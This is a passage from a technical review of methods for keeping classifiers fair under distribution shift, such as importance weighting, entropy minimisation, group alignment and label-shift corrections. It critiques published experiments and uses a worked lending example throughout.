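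Havaldar and colleagues set λ to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on their four datasets. Since ε is at least 1, the objective wasn't a valid upper limit on the three datasets where λ was below 1, and where λ was 1 it was valid only if the predictions were perfect. To check that ε is moderate, they compared the probabilities from a classifier trained on source data with those from one trained on target data. The ratio between them exceeded 5 for at most four people in each comparison. However, everyone in this check came from a validation set split off from the source data, so it provides little evidence about people whom the source hardly covers.

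Importance weights also return through the estimate of r. The method trains a second network F to stand in for r, choosing it to make the entropy term as large as possible subject to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} F(x_j) = 1, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \frac{1}{F(x_i)} = 1$$

With unlimited data, the true ratio r satisfies both conditions, so the maximum is at least as large as the term with r, and the upper limit still holds. But 1/F is an importance weight, and for the true ratio the second average has a variance of (E_source[w²] − 1)/n, the same quantity that makes weighting unstable. Havaldar and colleagues used larger batches of source records to reduce this variance. The two conditions also don't determine F, since F = 1 everywhere satisfies both whatever the shift. However, an error in F does less damage than an error in a weight, because exp(−F) stays between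 0 and 1.

### When confidence is a good guide

Minimising entropy makes sense if people with different outcomes form separate clusters. Confident predictions then require a boundary that runs through the gap between the clusters, and unlabelled target records show where that gap is.

Much of the evidence comes from test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained classifier using only unlabelled target data. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, applied it to a classifier that detects tumours in tissue images. At one new hospital, minimising entropy reduced the share of images classified as normal from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. At another, the share rose from 85.0% to 100%, although the true share was 49.6%. They argue that the shift had already moved many tumour images into the normal cluster, and the training then tightened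 that cluster.

We can't tell from low entropy which of these has happened. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of one method on blurred images that differed only in their random seed. Their final entropies were nearly equal, at 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%. Minimizing entropy can also make a classifier worse even if it starts out optimal. In an example with two normal distributions, *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) shows that the boundary with the lowest entropy is far from the optimal one. A boundary far from all the data makes every prediction confident.

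Records about people often lack the clusters. In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested Tent, a standard entropy-minimising method, on six tabular datasets, including one on home-equity credit. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two labels, fell by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points on five and stayed at 50% on the sixth. They attribute such failures to factors missing from the data that lead similar people to have different outcomes. The shifts in these datasets may also have changed P(Y | X), which would make the test harder than pure covariate shift.

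Unlike test-time adaptation, the method of Havaldar and colleagues keeps the source loss, which makes a total collapse less likely. They also report better results with the weighted entropy term than without it. Confident mistakes are still possible, however, and if only one group has shifted, they will tend to be concentrated in that group because the entropy term affects it most.

### Aligning the groups without labels

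The second added term is a fairness penalty, equal to the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups' representations in the target sample. A person's representation g(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from their covariates and then uses to make a prediction. The square of the Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared distance that one group's points would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

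If the distance is zero, any classifier that uses only g(x) satisfies demographic parity, and computing the distance requires no labels. Havaldar and colleagues chose alignment for that reason, but they evaluate the results mainly by equalized odds, which alignment doesn't guarantee.

The two criteria conflict whenever the groups' base rates, meaning their shares of positive labels, differ. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups have true positive rate T and false positive rate F. A group with base rate b then has a positive prediction rate of

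$$F + b\,(T - F)$$

If two groups have the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F but different base rates, their approval rates can be equal only if T = F, which means that the predictions are unrelated to the outcome. In the lending example's target population, 50% of group A and 38% of group B would repay. A rule with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 in both groups would approve 50% of A and 43% of B, and alignment would penalise it for this difference.

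The effect of demographic parity on error rates also depends on how the lender reaches it. The original rule approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 300 of 1,000 from B. The lender can reach parity by approving another 200 applicants from B with x = 0, chosen at random. B's true positive rate then rises from 0.63 to 0.74, close to A's 0.80, but its false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.35, well above A's 0.20. The lender can also reach parity by rejecting 200 applicants from A with x = 1, but A's true positive rate then falls to 0.48, below B's 0.63. A network whose only input is x can do neither, because it can align the groups only by ignoring x.

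Alignment can also reduce accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. This is because a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its positive prediction rate, and parity makes the positive prediction rate the same for both groups. In their census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, so under parity the error rates must add up to at least 0.197. They trained networks with an adversary that predicts sex from the representation. As they raised the adversary's influence from zero to its maximum, the gap in positive prediction rates fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The difference between the two groups' error rates hardly changed,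 going from 0.115 to 0.112.

Aligning the groups' representations separately among positives and among negatives would avoid the conflict. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove that any classifier built on such a representation satisfies equalized odds, and that its positive prediction rates differ between groups by no more than the base rates do. But this alignment requires knowing which examples are positive, and the target data has no labels.

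### When only one group has shifted

Asymmetric covariate shift, the kind in the worked lending example, is covariate shift in which only one group's covariates change:

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{target}}(x \mid A=0) &= P_{\text{source}}(x \mid A=0) \\
P_{\text{target}}(x \mid A=1) &\ne P_{\text{source}}(x \mid A=1)
\end{aligned}$$

Under such a shift, minimizing source loss while aligning the groups on the target can fail badly. Alignment gives the shifted group's target members nearly the same representations as the other group's. Because the other group hasn't shifted, its source records also have those representations, and they supply nearly all the labels in that region.

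Suppose applicants with low, middle and high incomes repay 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, whatever their group. Group A is half middle-income and half high-income in both the source and the target. Group B makes up a tenth of the source, where it has the same mix as A, but in the target it is half low-income and half middle-income. If other covariates reveal the group, the network can align the target perfectly by placing B's low earners with A's middle earners, and B's middle earners with A's high earners. At the first location, the source labels come only from A, so the classifier learns a repayment rate of 50%, but B's low earners repay 20% of the time. At the second location, it learns a rate of 77%, but B's middle earners repay 50% of the time.

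The problem barely affects the source loss, since the source data contain no low earners from B and few middle earners. The entropy term penalizes the 50% predictions at the first location, but predictions of 0% or 100% would reduce it equally. Minimizing it may lead the network to a better representation, and Havaldar and colleagues report improvements under this kind of shift, but their theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

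### Spreading labels within groups

Knowing which changes to a record preserve its label can supply some of the missing information. In a gender classifier for photographs, for example, rotating or brightening a face doesn't change the person's gender or race. An, Che and colleagues use such transformations to carry labels from source to target in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022).

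Their theory treats each combination of group and label separately. Two records in the same combination are neighbours if transformations can bring them close together. The main assumption, intra-group expansion, is that every small set V of records within a combination has a neighbourhood several times its size:

$$P(\text{neighbours of } V) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\} \quad \text{whenever } P(V) \le \alpha$$

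When a classifier is wrong on a small set of records, it is right about many of their neighbours, which lie outside the set. Its predictions must therefore differ between some records and their neighbours, and training can penalise that inconsistency without using any labels.

The theorem starts from a teacher classifier whose error rate is below a third in every combination. The student may disagree with the teacher on at most a share μ of each combination, and it minimises the largest inconsistency ρ. If the teacher's error rates differ by at most γ, the student's equalized odds gap, averaged over the two labels, is at most

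$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,(\gamma + \mu + c\,\rho)$$

where c can't exceed 1 divided by the upper limit on the teacher's error. With error rates between 8% and 10%, c = 10, μ = 0.08 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.044. With error rates between 23% and 25%, c = 4 and μ = 0.23, it is 0.19. These figures apply to an equal mixture of source and target. The gap on the target alone can be twice as large, plus the gap on the source.

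This doesn't require overlap, because transformations can connect a region of the target to the source. But it assumes that records with different labels never have the same covariates. Gender classification roughly satisfies this condition, but lending doesn't. For example, if 80% of applicants with x = 1 repay, the other 20% default with the same x, so no transformation of x can keep the two groups apart.

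In practice, nobody has a teacher that is accurate and fair on the target, so the network teaches itself:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, copy the current network to serve as the teacher.
2. Train on source labels with an adversarial fairness penalty, which discourages the network from encoding group membership.
3. Let the teacher label all source and target records, and keep the labels it is confident about.
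4. Train the network to give the same labels to transformed versions of those records. Average this loss within each combination of group and assigned label, and weight each combination inversely to its number of confident labels.

The weights in the last step make the method "fair". Ordinary consistency training tends to help most where the classifier is already accurate, whereas the inverse weights direct more training to combinations with few confident labels. However, the assigned labels can be wrong. If the teacher labels a repayer as a defaulter, that person ends up in the wrong combination.

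An and colleagues trained gender classifiers on one collection of face photographs and tested them on another, with race as the protected attribute.

| Method | Target accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Gap with less source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty on the source only | 74.4% | 9.8 points | 7.8 points |
| With ordinary consistency training | 83.9% | 9.3 points | 6.6 points |
| With fair consistency training | 85.5% | 5.7 points | 7.0 points |

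The improvement in fairness was substantial in the main test but disappeared in a second test, which used fewer labelled source photographs and more unlabelled target ones. In the second test, a network with no fairness training had a gap of 6.1 points. An and colleagues nevertheless describe the second result as consistent with the first. They also measure how much accuracy varies across the four combinations of race and gender, and their method was clearly better on that measure in both tests. But gender is the label here, so that measure also reflects differences between men and women, which equalized odds doesn't compare.

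For tabular data, suitable transformations are harder to find. An and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census records and applied it to the other states. They altered five of the ten covariates at a time, shifting age, education and working hours within a range and replacing others, such as place of birth, at random. They left sex, occupation and class of worker unchanged. The equalized odds gap fell in most states and accuracy rose slightly. The transformations assume that two people who differ only in their place of birth have similar incomes, and An and colleagues admit that better ones may exist. A lender would similarly need to know which changes to an applicant's record have little effect on repayment.

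An and colleagues also used target labels to select networks. For every method that trained on target data, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy minus unfairness on a labelled target validation set. They selected the source-only versions using source data. This favours both fair and ordinary consistency training over the source-only method, but doesn't favour fair over ordinary consistency training. A lender without target labels couldn't select a network this way.

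## How do the methods compare in experiments?

Rezaei et al. and Havaldar et al. each report that their own method does best. In Rezaei et al.'s experiments, their robust classifier with a fairness penalty usually had the smallest gap in true positive rates. In Havaldar et al.'s experiments, the same classifier did consistently worse than their network trained with weighted entropy and group alignment. Both papers also tested importance weighting, but under shifts so severe that it had little chance of working.

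### The smallest gap in ten of twelve settings

Rezaei and colleagues used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Covariates | Groups | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 10 | Race | Whether a defendant reoffends |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Gender | Good or bad credit |
| Drug | 1,885 | 11 | Race | Type of drug consumer |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 279 | Gender | Whether a patient has an irregular heartbeat |

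None of these datasets comes with a separate source and target, so the researchers created them by sampling. They scored each person on the first principal component of the covariates. They then drew 40% of the records as the source and another 40% as the target from the remaining records, each time favouring scores near the centre of a bell curve. The target's curve had the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. For the source's curve, they shifted that mean by α and divided that standard deviation by β, with (α, β) set to (0, 1), (1, 2) or (1.5, 3). They repeated each of the twelve combinations of dataset and setting ten times.

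The experiments compared the proposed method with six others. Three ignored fairness: logistic regression, importance-weighted logistic regression, and the plain robust classifier. Two accounted for fairness but not for the shift. The last, fair logistic regression with importance weights, accounted for both.

The new method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in ten of the twelve combinations, so weighted fair logistic regression had the smallest gap in at most two. In four of those ten, the new method's prediction error was also no higher than that of the best alternative. Rezaei and colleagues don't discuss the weighted method separately, but they report that on the German credit data the gap grew with the shift for every competing method except the plain robust classifier.

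The count of ten overstates the evidence for the fairness penalty. On COMPAS, the best strength for the penalty was close to zero under the larger shifts, and two simpler methods did almost as well, including the plain robust classifier, which has no fairness penalty. On Drug, the new method had a large gap under small shifts and outperformed the others only as the shift grew. On Arrhythmia, it had the smallest gap but a slightly higher error.

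The samples are also small. An Arrhythmia target sample has 181 people. If they divide evenly by gender and diagnosis, each gender has about 45 positives. A perfectly fair classifier with a true positive rate of 0.7 would then show an average gap of about 0.08 by chance. Averaging over ten runs doesn't remove this gap, because the measure is an absolute difference, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

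### What the weighted baseline was up against

In the two stronger settings, the source's curve is a half and a third as wide as the target's. Between normal populations, exact weights have infinite variance when that ratio is 0.71 or less. The real samples are not quite so extreme, because the curves only set the chance of drawing each record, and the records already cluster around the mean. If the scores are roughly normal, the ratio of the two spreads in the tails is

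$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\beta^2}}$$

which is 0.63 for β = 2 and 0.45 for β = 3. Both are still below the threshold.

Drawing without replacement also widens the source sample, because it needs 40% of all records and there are too few near its centre, so some have to come from further away. The target then has to come largely from elsewhere. Even in the mildest setting, where the two curves are identical, drawing the source first removes some of the people in the middle, which leaves the target with more people from the tails.

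Rezaei and colleagues added a constant to both estimated densities before computing the weights, 0.001 for Arrhythmia and 0.01 for the other datasets. With the 0.01 constant, a point with target density 0.1 and source density zero has a ratio of 0.11/0.01, or 11, before rescaling, instead of infinity. The weighted baselines therefore used something close to capped weights, so we can't infer from their results how exact weights would have performed.

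Choosing the L2 penalty as if there were no shift probably put the weighted baselines at a further disadvantage. A weighted fit behaves as if it had fewer records, so it usually needs a stronger penalty than an unweighted one.

### A near-complete split

Havaldar and colleagues also used Drug and Arrhythmia, along with two other datasets. One was a 2,213-record version of the Adult census data, used to predict incomes above $50,000. The other covered 2,185 American communities and was used to predict high rates of violent crime. They ran every method 50 times.

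Their shift was sharper. They too scored each record on the first principal component, but they drew the 40% that formed the target with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\gamma\,(c - b)}$$

where c is the score, b is the 60th percentile of the scores, and γ was 10 in the main experiments. Someone 0.3 units above b then almost always ends up in the target, while someone 0.3 units below has about a 3% chance. The standard deviation of the scores is at least 1, so this is a narrow band. The target is essentially the top 40% of the dataset along that component, and the source is the bottom 60%.

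The source and target barely overlap in such a test. The people who should get the largest weights rarely appear in the source, so no method of estimating weights could do well. Havaldar and colleagues call this a medium shift, but it is much more severe than what a lender would normally call medium.

These are the results on the Adult data. The gap is the difference in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points.

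| Method | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 17.7% | 5.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Alignment with KLIEP weights | 20.8% | 4.4 |
| Alignment with least-squares weights | 19.4% | 6.7 |
| Robust classifier with fairness penalty | 33.6% | 11.9 |
| Alignment with weighted entropy | 14.8% | 3.0 |

Both weighted methods had a higher error than the plain network, but unlike the plain network, they also aligned the two groups' representations, so the weights may not be the cause. A better comparison is Havaldar and colleagues' method with the entropy term switched off, which keeps the alignment but removes the weights. Its error was 23.8%. If the alignment penalty was equally strong in each case, weighting lowered the error by three to four points, and the harm came from alignment. This comparison is uncertain because the error without the entropy term had a standard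 deviation of 8.6 points across runs.

### Was the variance due to the weights?

The paper's most direct evidence for unstable weights comes from the Drug dataset, where the two weighted methods had up to 20 to 40 times the entropy method's variance in error and up to 10 to 12 times its variance in the equalized odds gap. Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to the variance of importance weighting in small samples.

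A network that gave nearly everyone the same label would better explain the entropy method's results on Drug. The method's error was 32.9%, with a standard deviation over 50 runs of 0.14 percentage points, or about one person in a target sample of about 754. Its equalized odds gap was 0.002. Such a network's error would be about the share of the rarer label, and its gap would be almost zero because it would treat both groups almost identically. Rewarding confident predictions can easily lead to such a network. If it did here, almost any classifier that made real distinctions would look unstable by comparison.

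An ablation that removed the entropy term supports this reading. When only one group's covariates shifted, the standard deviation of the error on the Drug dataset was 0.19 points with the term and 3.4 points without it, even though the version without it used no importance weights.

Low variance and a small gap are therefore not enough to show that a method works. On the communities data, the entropy method clearly distinguished between cases, but its equalized odds gap was still 0.33. When only one group shifted, a plain network and adversarial debiasing did about as well as the entropy method on this data.

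### Why the two papers disagree

The robust classifier had the smallest gap on Arrhythmia in one paper but did worse than the entropy method on that dataset in the other. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different amounts of target data. Rezaei and colleagues had as many target records as source records, while Havaldar and colleagues allowed only 50. The robust classifier needs density estimates, which are poor with so few points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the robust classifier still did worse on Adult with a larger target sample.

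The near-complete split probably matters more. For target people absent from the source, the robust classifier's predictions depend mostly on group, so it barely distinguishes between them. A network extrapolates instead, which happened to work on Adult, where even the plain network was right about 82% of the time. The robust classifier is designed for cases where extrapolation fails, and this test contained few of them.

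The choice of density-ratio estimator may also have changed the ranking. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compared fairness scores for regression models computed with different estimators, including logistic regression and least-squares fitting. The correlation between the scores from two estimators ranged from −0.65 to 0.82. The paper used density ratios to measure fairness rather than to correct for covariate shift, but its results show how much can depend on the estimator, which papers often treat as a detail.

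Finally, each team tuned and tested its own method. Havaldar and colleagues searched for good settings for the robust classifier, but they also chose separate penalty strengths for their own method on each dataset. On Adult, raising one of these penalties, the alignment penalty, from 0.01 to 1 increased the error from 14.8% to 42.3%.

### Weighting when group membership is missing

Weighting did better in an earlier study with an easier fairness criterion. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) covers firms that enter a new market but know people's race, gender or age in only one of the two markets. This is common because the law often restricts collecting such data.

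If the firm knows group membership only in the source, their method starts from ordinary importance weights ŵ and changes them as little as possible:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \sum_i |u_i - \hat w(x_i)|$$

subject to the condition that the weighted share of positive labels differs by at most δ between any two groups. Each group also keeps its share of the total weight. If the firm knows group membership only in the target, the method instead searches for source weights that produce a classifier with a low value of

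$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{k<l} (\bar s_k - \bar s_l)^2$$

where s̄ is a group's average score in the target. The first term estimates the target loss, and the second penalises differences between groups.

Coston and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In one, they trained a classifier on Americans with below-median incomes and used it to predict high healthcare costs for those with higher incomes, with groups defined by race and gender. In the other, they trained a classifier to predict loan repayment in one East African country and applied it in another, using data modelled on a real lender's, with groups defined by age and gender. The table gives the largest difference in positive prediction rates between any two groups, in percentage points. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

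| Method | Health AUC | Health gap | Loan AUC | Loan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Importance weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Fairness weights only | 0.799 | 18.5 | 0.640 | 7.7 |
| Both, groups known in source | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
| Both, groups known in target | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |

Correcting for both problems reduced the gap more than correcting for either alone. Importance weights alone slightly lowered the AUC in both tasks, so there is no sign that they improved accuracy. They also reduced the gap, but only by luck, since ordinary weighting isn't designed to produce parity. The smallest gap in the health task came with a large drop in AUC, because the researchers had set λ to 100 to see how far the gap could fall.

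These results concern demographic parity, so they don't show that weighting can equalize true positive rates.

### Shifts that researchers did not create

Creating a shift by sampling on the covariates leaves P(Y | X, A) unchanged by construction, so the experiments on principal components can't show whether covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for real populations, or how each method performs when that assumption fails. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found real shifts in medicine that were more complex than the literature often assumes.

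Sampling along a single component also tests only one direction of change. Testing more directions is easy. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) built 292 covariate shifts from three tabular datasets by splitting on one feature at a time. The direction matters because some shifts leave true positive rates unchanged. *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2025) compared fairness algorithms as data drifted and found that fairness sometimes deteriorated seriously, but that the size and direction of the drift did not predict the size and direction of the unfairness. In the constructed tests, by contrast, larger shifts generally produced larger gaps.

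The broadest comparison covers accuracy rather than fairness. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 22 methods on seven shifts in tabular data, with over 86,000 model configurations. The ranking of the methods changed from one shift to another, and the fairness methods were about as accurate as XGBoost, the standard tree-based model they were built on. Most of the natural shifts also changed the relation between covariates and outcome, so the researchers created one that did not. Using data on Californians, they made 80% of the source aged 25 or under and 80% of the target older. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and they attributed the entire drop to the shift in covariates.

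In that test, models that were more accurate on the source were usually more accurate on the target too, with an R² of 0.84. This helps a lender that has to choose settings without target labels, at least if it cares only about accuracy. Nobody has shown that the same holds for gaps in true positive rates.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) comes closer to the lender's problem. It trained income classifiers on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, with a limit on the gap in error rates between racial groups. Classifiers trained with a fairness constraint on Californian data exceeded the limit in all 11 states, as did those whose thresholds were adjusted after training. The paper's own method, STABLE, came closest to the limit in every state. However, the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from three further states.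 A bank that already operates in several regions could do this, but one entering its first new market would not have the data.

The same paper's results for Shifty conflict with earlier work. Shifty returns a classifier only when it can guarantee fairness with high confidence after a change in demographics. *Fairness guarantees under demographic shift*, which introduced the method, reports no loss of accuracy given enough training data. In the 2026 tests, Shifty achieved low unfairness, but its accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS and up to 30 points below unconstrained training on Adult. Like the robust classifier, Shifty performed much worse in a competitor's experiments than in those of its inventors.

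Larger datasets would settle some of these disputes, but label-based criteria need a lot of data. Ding and colleagues compared fairness methods on a reconstruction of the Adult data with 13,755 test records. When they set a high income threshold, so few people earned more than that that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became too wide to compare the methods meaningfully. The experiments on principal components used target samples 5 to 76 times smaller than this test set.

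## What if the relation between covariates and label has changed too?

The corrections for covariate shift assume that P(Y | X, A) is the same in the source and the target. In the worked example, the lender can see that the share of group B with x = 1 fell from 50% to 30%. If this was covariate shift, the gap in true positive rates is 0.17. But label shift within group B explains the same data. In the source, 80% of B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters have x = 1. If those two proportions stayed the same and only B's base rate π changed, then

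$$0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The classifier still approves 80% of the people in B who would repay, so the gap is zero.

| 1,000 target applicants from group B | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with x = 1, all approved | 300 | 300 |
| Would repay, with x = 1 | 240 | 133 |
| Would repay, with x = 0 | 140 | 33 |
| True positive rate | 0.63 | 0.80 |
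| Gap to group A | 0.17 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can create unfairness. Under covariate shift, the most accurate fair rule refuses 105 of the 500 applicants from A with x = 1. If the shift is actually label shift, that rule lowers A's true positive rate to 0.63 while B's stays at 0.80, a gap of 0.17 in the other direction.

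### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

More unlabelled data would not help the lender, because both explanations imply the same distribution of (X, A) in the target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this for accuracy. Even someone who knew the full source distribution and the target distribution of the covariates could not determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless the assumptions allowed only one P(Y | X) for the target, because if two candidates remain, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

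They illustrate this with two classes whose covariates follow bell curves, and state that every classifier has a different error under covariate shift than under label shift. That is slightly too strong, because if the classes are equally common in the source, a threshold midway between the curves has the same error under both. The lender's rule is a similar exception, with an accuracy of 0.80 under either shift. So even with a perfect estimate of target accuracy, the lender couldn't tell whether there is a gap in true positive rates.

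Allowing both kinds of shift at once leaves a wide range of answers. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, studies shifts in which the ratio of target to source density is a factor that depends on the covariates times a factor that depends on the label. Any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Within group B, it multiplies the odds of repaying by the same number c at both values of x. The source odds are 4 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = 0, so B's true positive rate is

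$$T_B = \frac{0.3\,q_1}{0.3\,q_1 + 0.7\,q_0}, \qquad q_1 = \frac{4c}{1+4c}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{0.25c}{1+0.25c}$$

Covariate shift is the case c = 1, and label shift is the case c = 0.2. Across all values of c, the rate ranges from 0.30 to 0.87, and every value in between fits the unlabelled data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the narrower assumption that the label and a few covariates shift together, while the distribution of the other covariates given these stays the same. This can help a lender with dozens of covariates, but it rules out nothing when there is only one covariate.

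Label shift, unlike covariate shift, is partly testable. It requires the target covariates in each group to be a mixture of those of the source's repayers and defaulters, where only the proportions can change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes estimating those proportions, reweighting the source accordingly and testing whether its covariates then match the target's. In the lending example, label shift can only produce shares of x = 1 between 20% and 80%, so a share of 10% would refute it but a share of 30% would not. Covariate shift allows any target covariates that the source covers, so no unlabelled sample within that range can refute it. Rejecting label shift therefore gives a lender no evidence that covariate shift holds.

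Knowing whether the covariates cause the label or the label causes the covariates can make one assumption more plausible. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, and label shift suits the reverse. Label shift therefore suits diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Lending is harder to classify. If something missing from the records, such as job security, affects both income and repayment, then in general neither assumption holds.

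### When base rates change within groups

Asiaee and Aryan analyse label shift that can differ between groups. P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, while each group's base rate π may move by a different amount. Equalized odds survives because a classifier's error rates in a group depend only on P(X | Y, A). Demographic parity generally doesn't, because a group with true positive rate T and false positive rate F has a positive prediction rate of F + π(T − F), which moves with its base rate. If an informative classifier satisfies parity in the source, it also does so in the target only if

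$$(\pi_0' - \pi_0)(T_0 - F_0) = (\pi_1' - \pi_1)(T_1 - F_1)$$

where the primes mark target base rates. If the classifier separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, this means both base rates must change by the same number of percentage points.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still have serious problems, as the lender's does in the example. Among approved borrowers, 80% of those from A repay, but only 44% of those from B do. This violates predictive parity, which requires the two proportions to be equal. The lender also loses money on many of its loans to B.

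Identifying the fairness gaps without target labels takes three steps. The lender estimates T and F for each group from source labels, counts the rate of positive predictions in the unlabelled target sample, and solves for the new base rate:

$$\pi' = \frac{\text{target rate of positive predictions} - F}{T - F}$$

For group B this is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.6, or 1/6. The lender can then calculate the target error rate and predictive parity gap from T, F and π'. The estimate of π' is noisy when T and F are close, which is why Asiaee and Aryan's error bound for the demographic parity gap has T − F in a denominator. The lender doesn't need π' for that gap, though, because it can count positive predictions directly.

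Under this assumption, importance weighting adds no noise to true positive rates. All positives in a group have the same weight, so the source rate applies unchanged. For the hospital with 40 ill minority patients, the standard error of the gap would be 0.076 instead of 0.13. The smaller error isn't a reason for the hospital to choose the assumption, because the estimate is wrong if the assumption is false.

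Asiaee and Aryan also propose a procedure for restoring demographic parity:

1. Train a model on the source whose probabilities are accurate within each group.
2. Estimate each group's target base rate, with the formula above or with an iterative method. The iterative method corrects everyone's probability using a guess at the base rate, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats.
3. Correct each probability p with the weights v₁ = π'/π and v₀ = (1 − π')/(1 − π):

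$$p' = \frac{v_1\,p}{v_0 + (v_1 - v_0)\,p}$$

4. For each of several approval rates, find the threshold in each group that approves that share of the target sample. Keep the approval rate with the lowest estimated error among those that meet the parity tolerance.

For an applicant from B with x = 1, step 3 lowers the estimated probability of repaying from 0.80 to 0.44. But the correction matters only for choosing the approval rate, because it never changes the order of applicants within a group. At a given rate, the lender approves the same people with or without it.

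In a simulation that swapped the groups' base rates from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, the parity gap was 0.106 without adaptation, 0.020 with the full procedure and 0.023 with new thresholds but no correction. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0% with either method. The equalized odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, had stayed at 0.03 under the shift, but restoring parity raised it to 0.15.

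On census income data, the procedure reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 under a moderate shift, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan created this shift by resampling within each combination of group and label, which makes their assumption true by construction. They also describe a test on medical expenditure data, where base rates changed naturally between years, but report no results from it. The experiments therefore confirm the theorems but don't show how often real shifts take this form.

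### Choosing features with a causal graph

P(Y | X, A) may differ between populations even when the distribution of Y given a subset of the covariates stays the same. Singh and colleagues look for such a subset with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They add a variable C for the population a record comes from, with arrows from C to whatever differs between populations. A set of features S is usable for prediction if Y is independent of C given S, so that P(Y | S) is the same in every population.

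In the flu example, C has arrows to temperature and age group. The same temperature reading can mean different chances of flu at different clinics, so S excludes temperature.

Fairness requires a second condition. For equalized odds, S must be independent of C given Y and A, so that P(S | Y, A) stays the same. The algorithm ranks all subsets of the features by their source error, picks the best one that satisfies both conditions according to the graph, and trains a fair classifier on the source with those features. If no subset qualifies, it returns no classifier. It needs no target data, but it can use unlabelled target records to weight the loss. Twenty covariates give about a million subsets, so Singh and colleagues suggest discarding unhelpful features first.

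If S includes group membership, the two conditions together fix P(Y | S) and P(S | Y, A). When all their probabilities are positive, these determine the joint distribution of S and Y within each group, so only the groups' shares of the population can change. The method therefore can't help in the lending example, where the mix within group B changed. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their second condition excludes shifts in direct causes of the outcome, and their first excludes label shift.

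A case study on kidney injury used records of about 24,000 intensive-care patients. The researchers reduced the share of women in the source data from 40% to 25% and deleted the result of one blood test from half of the target records. When they left that test out of the features, a fairness constraint reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47%, and a measure of predictive performance fell by 0.8%. They caution that deleting values mixes the problem of adapting to a new population with that of handling missing data. In the flu simulation, dropping temperature also reduced accuracy when the shift was small, because the method is designed for larger shifts than the one that occurs.

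All this depends on the graph, which has to come from knowledge of the subject because nobody can test the conditions for equalized odds or equal opportunity without target labels. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving out an arrow only when there is good evidence against it. A graph with too many arrows may leave the lender without a classifier, but one with too few can produce an unfair classifier that seems safe.

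### A range of group compositions

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives guarantees for many possible targets at once, as long as they differ from the source only in group composition. It covers three kinds of change:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of the population | P(X, Y \| A) | Demographic parity |
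| Each group's share of the positives | P(X \| Y, A) and P(Y) | Equal opportunity |
| Each group's share of the positives and of the negatives | P(X \| Y, A) and P(Y) | Equalized odds |

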